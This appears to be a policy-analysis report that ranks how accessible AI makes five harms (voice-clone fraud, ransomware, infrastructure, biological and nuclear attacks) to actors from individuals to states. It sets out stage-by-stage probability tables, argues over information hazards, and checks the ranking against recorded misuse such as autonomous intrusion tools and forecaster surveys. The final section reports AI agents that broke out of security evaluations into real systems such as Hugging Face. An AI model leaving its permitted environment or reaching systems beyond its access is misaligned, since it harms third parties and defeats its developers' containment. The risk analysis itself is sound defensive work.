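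Criminals planning a ransomware attack can buy access to a company's network from other criminals. The average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures quoted by The Record, though much of the cheap access is hard to use. Rapid7 found an average asking price of $113,275 for access to much larger organisations. The individual could afford 22 purchases at $439 but none at $113,275. Prices are a poor guide to what a state can do, however. RAND points out that states reuse tools and infrastructure they have already paid for, so one more attack costs them far less than the full price.

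Some inputs change for reasons unrelated to attackers' skill. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that the share of ransomware victims who paid fell from 78.9 percent in 2022 to 28.8 percent in 2025. At the 2022 rate, the gang's chance of being paid for a single attack would be 5 percent instead of 1.9 percent.

The effect of AI on computer attacks depends on whether it advises people or does the work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study in which AI help gave people no statistically significant advantage on practice hacking tasks, and they almost never solved the harder ones. The researchers later gave the same tasks to newer AI agents, which solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The scores below assume that the actor has such agents, without working safeguards.

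Attacks on infrastructure score lower than ransomware because a practice task is much simpler than a real power network. Sulmeyer (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects, partly because attackers struggle to predict what their operations will do and to assemble enough experts. AI could ease the shortage of experts, but an attacker who cannot test on the real network would still face much of the uncertainty about what the attack would do.

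For the biological attack, the individual's knowledge score rises fourfold, in line with the gain novices showed on written biology tasks. The execution score barely changes, because the Active Site trial found little or no benefit in the laboratory. The state's score for nuclear materials comes from the tally in which 7 of 18 interested states (39 percent) succeeded with centrifuge enrichment.

### The scores

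The table gives each chance as a percentage, without AI and then with it. A single number means that AI makes no difference.

| Harm and actor | Knowledge | Materials or access | Execution | Avoiding detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voice-clone fraud** | | | | |
| Individual | 70 → 95 | 80 → 90 | 15 → 60 | 60 |
| Small group | 90 → 95 | 95 | 40 → 85 | 70 |
| Organisation | 95 | 95 | 60 → 90 | 80 |
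| State | 95 | 95 | 80 → 90 | 90 |
| **Ransomware** | | | | |
| Individual | 20 → 60 | 50 → 60 | 20 → 45 | 50 |
| Small group | 70 → 85 | 80 → 90 | 70 → 85 | 75 |
| Organisation | 90 → 95 | 90 → 95 | 85 → 90 | 75 |
| State | 95 | 95 | 90 → 95 | 90 |
| **Infrastructure** | | | | |
| Individual | 5 → 30 | 10 → 15 | 5 → 10 | 40 |
| Small group | 30 → 55 | 25 → 35 | 15 → 25 | 40 |
| Organisation | 60 → 75 | 50 → 60 | 30 → 40 | 50 |
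| State | 90 → 95 | 80 → 85 | 60 → 70 | 70 |
| **Biological attack** | | | | |
| Individual | 10 → 40 | 15 | 3 → 4 | 60 |
| Small group | 30 → 55 | 35 | 10 → 12 | 60 |
| Organisation | 70 → 80 | 60 | 25 → 30 | 50 |
| State | 95 | 95 | 60 → 65 | 80 |
| **Nuclear device** | | | | |
| Individual | 10 → 30 | 0.001 | 2 → 3 | 50 |
| Small group | 30 → 60 | 0.01 | 15 → 20 | 50 |
| Organisation | 60 → 75 | 0.1 | 40 → 50 | 50 |
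| State | 90 → 95 | 40 → 45 | 70 → 75 | 70 |

### Two ways to compute the ranking

Multiplying the four stages gives the chance that the whole project succeeds, in percent:

| | Individual | Small group | Organisation | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone fraud | 5.0 → 31 | 24 → 54 | 43 → 65 | 65 → 73 |
| Ransomware | 1.0 → 8.1 | 29 → 49 | 52 → 61 | 73 → 77 |
| Infrastructure | 0.01 → 0.18 | 0.45 → 1.9 | 4.5 → 9.0 | 30 → 40 |
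| Biological attack | 0.03 → 0.14 | 0.63 → 1.4 | 5.3 → 7.2 | 43 → 47 |
| Nuclear device | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 18 → 22 |

Taking the weakest stage gives much higher numbers, which are scores rather than chances of success:

| | Individual | Small group | Organisation | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone fraud | 15 → 60 | 40 → 70 | 60 → 80 | 80 → 90 |
| Ransomware | 20 → 45 | 70 → 75 | 75 | 90 |
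| Infrastructure | 5 → 10 | 15 → 25 | 30 → 40 | 60 → 70 |
| Biological attack | 3 → 4 | 10 → 12 | 25 → 30 | 60 → 65 |
| Nuclear device | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 40 → 45 |

The two methods give different rankings in several places. Without AI, the product ranks fraud above ransomware in likelihood of success for the individual, but the weakest-stage rule reverses that order. The weakest-stage rule also ranks an infrastructure attack above a biological attack for the individual, the small group and the organisation, while the product ranks it below. With AI, the rankings still differ on fraud and ransomware for the small group, and on infrastructure and biological attacks for the state.

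The two methods disagree only about the order of neighbouring harms. Fraud and ransomware swap places, as do infrastructure and biology, but no harm moves from one pair to the other.

In percentage points, AI raises the chance of success most for fraud. The small group gains 30 points and the individual 26, because imitating a voice was the hardest stage and AI now does it. The largest proportional increase is for an individual attacking infrastructure, whose chance of success rises eighteenfold but remains below 0.2 percent.

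The individual's chance of success at a biological attack rises about fivefold under the product, but the weakest-stage score rises only from 3 to 4. Most of the gain comes from knowledge, which was never the weakest stage.

In this table, AI gives the largest relative gains to individuals, but that is a result of the scores chosen. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and found that AI did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones.

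### Why the nuclear device stays last

The nuclear device ranks last for every actor under both methods. For the three non-state actors, the materials score alone is enough to put it last. Even if AI made knowledge, execution and avoiding detection certain, the small group's chance of succeeding with a nuclear device would equal its chance of getting fissile material, 0.01 percent, still far below its 1.4 percent chance for a biological attack.

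If someone gave the small group the material, its chance of success with AI would be 6 percent, and the device would move up to third place. The device would rank above a biological attack only if the group's chance of getting the material rose from 0.01 percent to about 23 percent.

AI can copy advice and software but not fissile material, which has to be made in an industrial plant. On Brookings' figures, one of the Manhattan Project's enrichment plants cost about $5.8 billion in 1996 prices, or 58 times the organisation's entire budget. A modern plant could be much smaller and cheaper, but the organisation would also have to build and run it for years without anyone stopping it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) similarly concludes that even with perfect knowledge, only large, state-like actors could build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person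 could exploit a flaw in banking software.

A nuclear weapon's last place in the ranking is much less certain for the state. A state that already had the material would have a 50 percent chance of success with AI, which would put a nuclear weapon ahead of both an infrastructure attack and a biological attack. As a rough check, only 3 of the 10 nuclear weapons projects that Hymans counted after 1970 succeeded. The table's 18 percent without AI is lower, but those three projects took about 17 years on average, and the example allows ten.

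### Which ranks survive different scores

One way to test the ranking is to halve or double the odds of success at every stage. A score of 50 percent then becomes 33 or 67, and a score of 10 becomes 5 or 18. The table shows the lowest and highest resulting products for each harm with AI.

| | Individual | Small group | Organisation | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone fraud | 14–52 | 33–72 | 45–80 | 55–85 |
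| Ransomware | 1.8–23 | 27–69 | 40–77 | 61–88 |
| Infrastructure | 0.02–1.3 | 0.3–8.4 | 2.1–24 | 19–61 |
| Biological attack | 0.02–0.9 | 0.2–5.9 | 1.7–21 | 26–66 |
| Nuclear device | below 0.001 | below 0.01 | 0.003–0.08 | 8.5–43 |

For the individual, the small group and the organisation, the harms fall into three classes that never overlap. Fraud and ransomware are the most accessible, followed by infrastructure and biology, and then the nuclear device. The order within the first two classes is not robust, so the example gives no good reason to rank fraud above ransomware or infrastructure above biology.

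For the state, almost the only stable result is that fraud and ransomware are easier than a nuclear device. A capable state could probably do any of the five, so small changes in the scores can reorder them. RAND's experts similarly agreed much more about what the three weaker levels of attacker could do than about the two strongest.

Doubling the odds may be too weak a test. Murray and colleagues gave one step of the ransomware attack a best estimate of 50 percent and a range of 20 to 90 percent, so the odds could be as low as a quarter of the best estimate or as high as nine times it. If the odds at every stage in the example can be wrong by a factor of four, the first two classes overlap for all three non-state actors. The nuclear device still comes last for each of them, though only narrowly for the organisation.

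These tests are also harsh because they assume that every score for a harm is wrong in the same direction. If all nine technical steps in Murray and colleagues' ransomware estimate are set to the bottom of their ranges, the 6.4 percent chance falls to 0.1 percent, and if all are set to the top, it rises to 43 percent. Neither extreme is likely, so Murray and colleagues draw random values from the ranges thousands of times and report the spread. A rank that passes the harsher tests is fairly reliable, though failing them doesn't show that a rank is wrong.

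Careful estimates of AI's effect can differ widely. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect for the ransomware attack on smaller companies, and the team also had a language model play several experts. In some cases the human experts expected an increase in total harm more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. They disagreed mostly about quantities such as the number of attackers, and their estimates of the chances of success were usually close. This is mildly encouraging for an accessibility ranking, which needs only those chances.

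### When the same people pass every stage

The product is too low if the scores are averages for a whole tier, because groups that are good at one stage are often good at the others.

Take the small group attacking infrastructure without AI. Its scores of 30, 25, 15 and 40 percent give a product of 0.45 percent. Suppose these are averages over two kinds of group, which differ in the first three stages:

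| | Share of groups | Knowledge | Access | Execution | Avoiding detection | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 10% | 93 | 88 | 78 | 40 | 25.5% |
| Others | 90% | 23 | 18 | 8 | 40 | 0.13% |
| Average | | 30 | 25 | 15 | 40 | 2.7% |

The averages are the same as before, but the true chance of success is 2.7 percent, six times their product. That would also put infrastructure above a biological attack, which has a 0.63 percent chance, unless the stages of the biological attack were correlated too.

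The weakest stage sets an upper limit on the chance of success. If only 15 percent of groups can carry out the execution stage, no more than 15 percent can succeed overall. When the scores are averages and groups skilled at one stage tend to be skilled at the others, the true chance lies between the product of the stage scores and the weakest stage's score. For this group, that is an uncomfortably wide range of 0.45 to 15 percent.

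Repeated attempts are not independent either. If a ransomware gang made 200 attacks a year, each with an independent 1.9 percent chance of bringing in a payment, it would be paid at least once in 98 percent of years. But suppose half of all gangs have a 3.7 percent chance per attack and half have 0.1 percent. The average is still 1.9 percent, yet only 59 percent of gangs would be paid in a given year, because the less capable gangs keep failing for the same reasons. Correlation between attempts therefore lowers the chance of at least one success, even though correlation between stages raises the chance that any single attempt succeeds.

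Murray and colleagues reduce the first problem by asking experts for the chance that each step succeeds, given success at the previous one. They also draw all the values in each simulated attack from the same expert, so an expert who is optimistic about one step stays optimistic about the rest. An analyst could go further by splitting a tier into skilled and unskilled members, as in the table above, but would then have to estimate the size of each group.

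### Could publishing a ranking help attackers?

A ranking might direct people towards the harms they are most likely to achieve. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls this an attention hazard, meaning that drawing attention to a powerful idea can increase risk even if the idea is already public. Someone who wants to cause harm has a vast number of options, and a list of the best ones shortens the search. Bostrom adds that the better defenders identify their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

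Lewis and colleagues write that this has happened at least once, when American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological programme.

The obvious reply is that coarse classes contain very little an attacker can use. People already know that phone fraud is easier than building a nuclear bomb. A would-be attacker who reads that a class such as "infrastructure" is moderately accessible still has to choose a target, find a method and carry out the attack.

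This is a good reply to the worry that a ranking would work as a set of instructions, but a weaker reply to Bostrom's. Al-Qaeda reacted to concern about a whole category of weapon, which is as coarse as anything in the example. News that AI had moved a harm into an easier class could have the same effect, particularly if it came from a government or a leading AI company.

The scores for separate stages are more sensitive than the totals. Lewis and colleagues argue that if a harmful project needs several pieces of information, the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous to publish. A detailed stage table would show attackers which piece that was, and a ranking that also explained how AI helped with it would be worse. They also think the hazard depends on the audience, because a few sophisticated attackers probably know the easy facts already, while many unsophisticated ones might never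 work them out. By that argument, detailed scores for individuals are riskier to publish than detailed scores for states.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. In 2013, researchers withheld the genetic sequence of a newly reported toxin because existing antitoxins did not seem to work against it. This also limited who could develop a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original finding. An accessibility ranking with secret scores could similarly be wrong for years, and policymakers might spend money on the wrong defences.

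Clumsy secrecy can be worse than either choice. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable, and a published table with one row blacked out would invite that conclusion. Analysts should therefore decide what to publish before they start scoring, and apply the same rule to every harm.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, the definitions and the broad classes, and to let a varied group of outside experts check the stage scores in private. The public would lose little, because the sensitivity test suggests that the exact order within a class is mostly noise. A government could still learn from the broad classes whether a harm is within reach of individuals or only of states.

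## Checking a ranking against recorded misuse

By the end of 2026, governments and companies had recorded enough AI-assisted attacks for only a rough test of a ranking of harms. Nearly all the recorded cases are computer intrusions, most of the attackers are unidentified, and no AI-assisted biological or nuclear attack is known.

### Scoring the ranking

Before anyone counts events, the analyst should write down the expected order, what qualifies as an event, which sources investigators will use and when they will stop counting. Otherwise it is too easy to pick definitions that make the ranking look right. Once this is recorded, investigators count events by harm and by actor tier, and the analyst compares the resulting order with the expected one.

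A standard way to compare them is Spearman's rank correlation. With n harms and no ties, it is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

The table below takes its expected order from the worked example, for a small group with AI. The counts are invented.

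| Harm | Expected rank | Events in a year | Observed rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone fraud | 1 | 600 | 2 | 1 |
| Ransomware | 2 | 900 | 1 | 1 |
| Infrastructure | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Biological attack | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Nuclear device | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders give a correlation at least that high, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

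The score is still less impressive than it looks, because most people could guess that fraud and ransomware are common, that attacks on infrastructure and biological attacks are rare, and that home-made nuclear weapons are rarer still. Someone who knew only that and ordered each pair at random would also score 0.9 on average. A fair test should therefore check whether the ranking beats a simple baseline, such as last year's counts, just as nuclear forecasters had to beat the rule of always predicting "no".

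Counting recorded misuse by actor as well as by harm would be a harder test, because the analyst would have to rank 20 combinations of actor and harm instead of five harms. But it requires knowing who the attackers were.

### What governments and companies recorded

In 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, AI agents mapped the targets' weak points, broke in, moved from system to system and analysed what they found. OpenAI and Google publish similar threat reports, and their 2025 reports mostly described attackers who used AI to do familiar work faster.

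By late 2026 much of the activity involved software that anyone could download. ARTEX is a free AI tool for testing an organisation's defences. The user sets a goal, and the software splits it into steps, runs the attack tools, reads the results and picks the next move, against many targets at once. Attackers adopted it within weeks of its release in July 2026, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. A search for ARTEX control panels on the public internet, covering June to late November, found 8,427, and 90 percent of them first appeared after the takedown. (Some belong to researchers and companies testing their own systems, so this measures access to the tool and not attacks.)

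Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike have each named one of the attackers who used ARTEX. Microsoft said that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, used it to try to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. CrowdStrike linked the tool to Vapor Panda, a group based in China that targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine.

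The Vapor Panda figures are unusually useful because they include the failures. Fewer than 4.5 percent of the targets ended up with malware. But if an attempt means a whole project, as in the worked example, the campaign counts as one successful attempt.

On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that campaigns using automated AI tools had targeted government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The tools automated the work from reconnaissance to data theft, but people still directed them. The FBI named no victims and gave no count. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that it also did not identify those responsible or announce any arrests. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend American government networks, said it had responded to "numerous" incidents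 but did not distinguish attempted from successful break-ins.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In its view, AI made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited old weaknesses, and the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, good basic security would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Martin adds that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using ARTEX.

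Japan has the best numbers and the least information about AI. Companies there must report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the totals for unauthorised access:

| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| Year to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
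| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The daily rate rose fivefold from one month to the next, but the statistics don't cover who the attackers were or which tools they used. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, says only that people think many of the attackers had help from AI. The rise came at about the time ARTEX was spreading and British officials were seeing more attacks, so AI is a plausible cause, but the timing doesn't show how much of the rise AI explains.

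There is less public information about fraud. In 2025 an FBI official said that China and criminal groups were making the broadest use of AI. TechSpot reports that criminals used it to invent business profiles and write more convincing phishing messages. The FBI's annual report on digital crime now has a section on AI, according to CyberScoop.

For infrastructure, several American agencies issued an advisory in August 2026 describing attackers' use of AI-written scripts against Siemens industrial controllers. PC Gamer's *This is not a theoretical risk—it is an active threat* reports that the advisory called the activity "reconnaissance and capability development". That is an early stage of an attack, far short of cutting off electricity.

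This record fits the worked example's broad order, with computer crime common and the other harms rare or absent, but nearly everyone would have predicted that. The example's list of five harms also omits espionage and data theft, which make up much of the best-documented misuse.

The actors fit the example less well. In the example, individuals got the largest relative gains from AI, but all three named groups are organised teams, and at least one is aligned with a state. That could mean AI helps skilled attackers most, or only that security companies try harder to identify foreign spies than small-time criminals. Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's Cyber Division, emphasises criminal groups, which are in the middle of the scale. ThreatBeat quotes his view that many of them now have "nation-state-type capabilities" because of AI. If so, the gap between RAND's crime syndicates and its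 state-backed groups has narrowed, and an analyst can no longer infer from a sophisticated attack that a state was behind it.

### Why the counts can mislead

Investigators find some kinds of AI use much more easily than others. Tools like ARTEX are noisy, so defenders can detect them, although the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier. A phishing message written by a chatbot may look just like one written by a person. If AI plays a part in 1,000 frauds and 100 intrusions, and investigators recognise its role in 5 percent of the frauds and 80 percent of the intrusions, they will record 50 frauds and 80 intrusions. Intrusions will then rank above frauds in the records, even though AI played a part in ten times as many frauds.

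AI companies can report only the misuse they can see. Anthropic can search its own customers' conversations, but it can't see what someone does with an open-weight model on a private computer. The NCSC says attackers have been combining the new tools with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers, so the companies' reports probably miss a growing share of misuse. Incentives also affect what gets reported. A company may not want to advertise that criminals use its product, but a report about catching spies makes its monitoring look good. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe.

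Sources also differ in what they count as one incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases built largely from news stories, files an incident that closely resembles a known one as a "variant". This suits a catalogue of ways in which AI can go wrong, but a thousand copies of one scam could appear as a single incident with variants. Japan's reports can count one attack many times, because an attack on a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to report a leak. Some of October's 830 reports may therefore come from the same attack. The statistics also leave out financial and telecommunications companies.

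Motive affects the counts even if investigators find every case, because a hard crime that many people attempt can produce more events than an easy one that few attempt. An analyst who used such counts to test a ranking of accessibility could conclude, wrongly, that the ranking was upside down. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* avoids this by estimating attackers' capability and their willingness separately. (A worm is a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another.)

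Comparing growth instead of totals removes some of these distortions. Investigators might find a tenth of the cases of one crime and half the cases of another, but if those shares stay the same, they cancel out when the analyst divides each crime's count by its count the year before. The analyst can then test the predicted uplift against the growth in recorded cases. In the worked example, AI made a small group about four times as likely to succeed against infrastructure, but less than twice as likely with ransomware. Recorded attacks on infrastructure should grow faster than recorded ransomware attacks, provided that the number of attempts at each doesn't change.

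The number of attempts will probably rise, because easier crimes attract more people and an AI agent lets each attacker try more often. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals. The NCSC's account suggests that much of the change so far has been in the number of attempts rather than in the chance that each one succeeds.

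Defenders improve too. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in the system's core in one month of 2026, and the NCSC's chief executive said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. If defenders kept pace with attackers, the number of break-ins would stay flat and a count would show no uplift, however much attackers' tools improved. In an older example, better security made major worm attacks much harder, and states carried out the recent ones. A fall in the number of worms therefore doesn't mean that individual hackers became less skilled.

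The result can depend even on the date of the count. As of 3 November 2026, experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the large number of newly discovered flaws, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a rise that had begun in September. The two statements concern slightly different things, but an analyst who stopped counting in October could easily have missed the change.

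The ability to count attacks also varies. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reports that CISA lost more than a third of its staff in 2025. Congress also let a programme lapse that had protected companies from liability when they shared information about threats. A drop in American reports after these changes would have been weak evidence of fewer attacks.

### What zero events can show

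*Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, September 2026) still treats AI-enabled biological weapons as something to prepare for before anyone proves that they work. The absence of attacks is good news, but it is very weak evidence of how accessible such an attack is.

The rule of three gives a rough idea of how little we can infer from an absence of recorded misuse. If something has not happened in n independent trials, the 95 percent upper limit on its chance per trial is about 3/n. This is because an event with chance p per trial has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of never occurring in n trials, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n.

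The same rule applies to periods measured in years. Two years without an AI-enabled biological attack put the upper limit at 1.5 attacks a year, so the record for 2025 and 2026 is consistent with a true average of one a year. Lowering the limit to 0.015 attacks a year would take 200 years without an attack, and AI systems would have to stay the same throughout.

The relevant trials for accessibility are attempts. If investigators knew of 20 attempts and all had failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 15 percent. In the worked example, a small group with AI had a 1.4 percent chance of success at a biological attack, and it would take more than 200 failures to show that the true figure was lower. Nobody knows how many attempts there have been. Most of Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks went unnoticed outside the cult, and a group that gave up in the laboratory might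 leave no trace. If nobody has tried, the lack of attacks is no evidence of how difficult they are.

Categories with zero events also tie. In a real count for these two years, biological and nuclear attacks would share last place, so the count could not show which is easier.

Finding no recorded events is informative only when a ranking implies many. If an analyst had predicted 50 AI-enabled power cuts a year, one year without any would be enough to reject the prediction.

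### What forecasters expected

Researchers can at least ask experts about harms that have not happened. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Their main question was how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, whether by accident or on purpose.

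The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test on which models now far outscore experts. Most participants thought AI would not match such a team until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

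The experts also thought safeguards would help a great deal. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25 percent a year. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On this view, how accessible a biological attack is depends as much on controls over materials as on the model.

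Forecasts in a second survey erred in the opposite direction. Before the results of the Active Site laboratory trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people how many of the novices would complete all three core tasks. The table shows the median forecasts.

| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
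| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

In the first survey, AI did well on a written test sooner than forecasters expected. In the second, they overestimated how much it would help beginners with lab work. No single correction would have fixed both errors, because someone who concluded from the first survey that AI always arrives early would have done worse on the second.

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues found the opposite for nuclear weapons, where specialists did better than generalists. There were only 17 virologists, so the difference may be partly luck. After years of doing the work, they may also have forgotten how hard it is to learn.

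When 65 of the 77 later saw the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

Those figures are hard to reconcile with the first survey. By the time of the second, AI had already met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5 percent, yet the new panel's median was still 0.3 percent, even under a broader definition that included outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. Perhaps the new panel thought the written test mattered less, or people give a higher number when a question draws their attention to a particular danger. Either way, the 1.5 percent figure is not a settled estimate. The middle half of the second panel's first answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.

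An estimate for one actor tier would be more useful for an accessibility ranking. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a 0.15 percent annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic, rising to 1 percent under its assumptions about help from AI. These estimates are also very uncertain.

Since September 2026 the institute has also published forecasts by AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median forecast of four leading models was a 6 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Human experts who answered a similar question in May and June said 2 percent. One AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July, so the models' forecasts deserve some weight. But the four forecasts ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent,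 and skill on questions that already have answers may not carry over to an unprecedented event. The models were probably also trained on much of what the human experts have written, so their agreement or disagreement with the experts isn't fully independent evidence.

The forecast probability depends greatly on the severity of the event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, in the same round of the expert survey, both experts and superforecasters thought a major but less extreme AI-driven harm was more likely than not by 2050. Either number is useless for comparing harms without its severity threshold.

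Forecasts of nearer and more ordinary events are the easiest to check. In the second survey, the median forecaster expected 7 percent of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated its trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. In November 2026 the NCSC, the UK's cyber agency, predicted AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026). Scoring the NCSC's prediction requires a definition of "attack". CISA has already dealt with AI-assisted incidents at American infrastructure organisations, so stealing files from a water company might count as a success for the forecast even if the theft didn't interrupt the water supply.

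### Harm with no malicious actor

An index of actors has no place for harms without a malicious human actor. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

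Putting such cases in the row for well-funded organisations would wrongly treat a developer's failure to contain its agents as a deliberate attack by the developer. Uplift also has no clear meaning here, since there is no attacker whose chance of success could rise. It would be more useful to measure how often agents leave the systems they are supposed to stay in, per thousand evaluations or hours of use, and how much damage they do. Investigators should count these events separately from attacks that people direct, even when the agents use the same methods.
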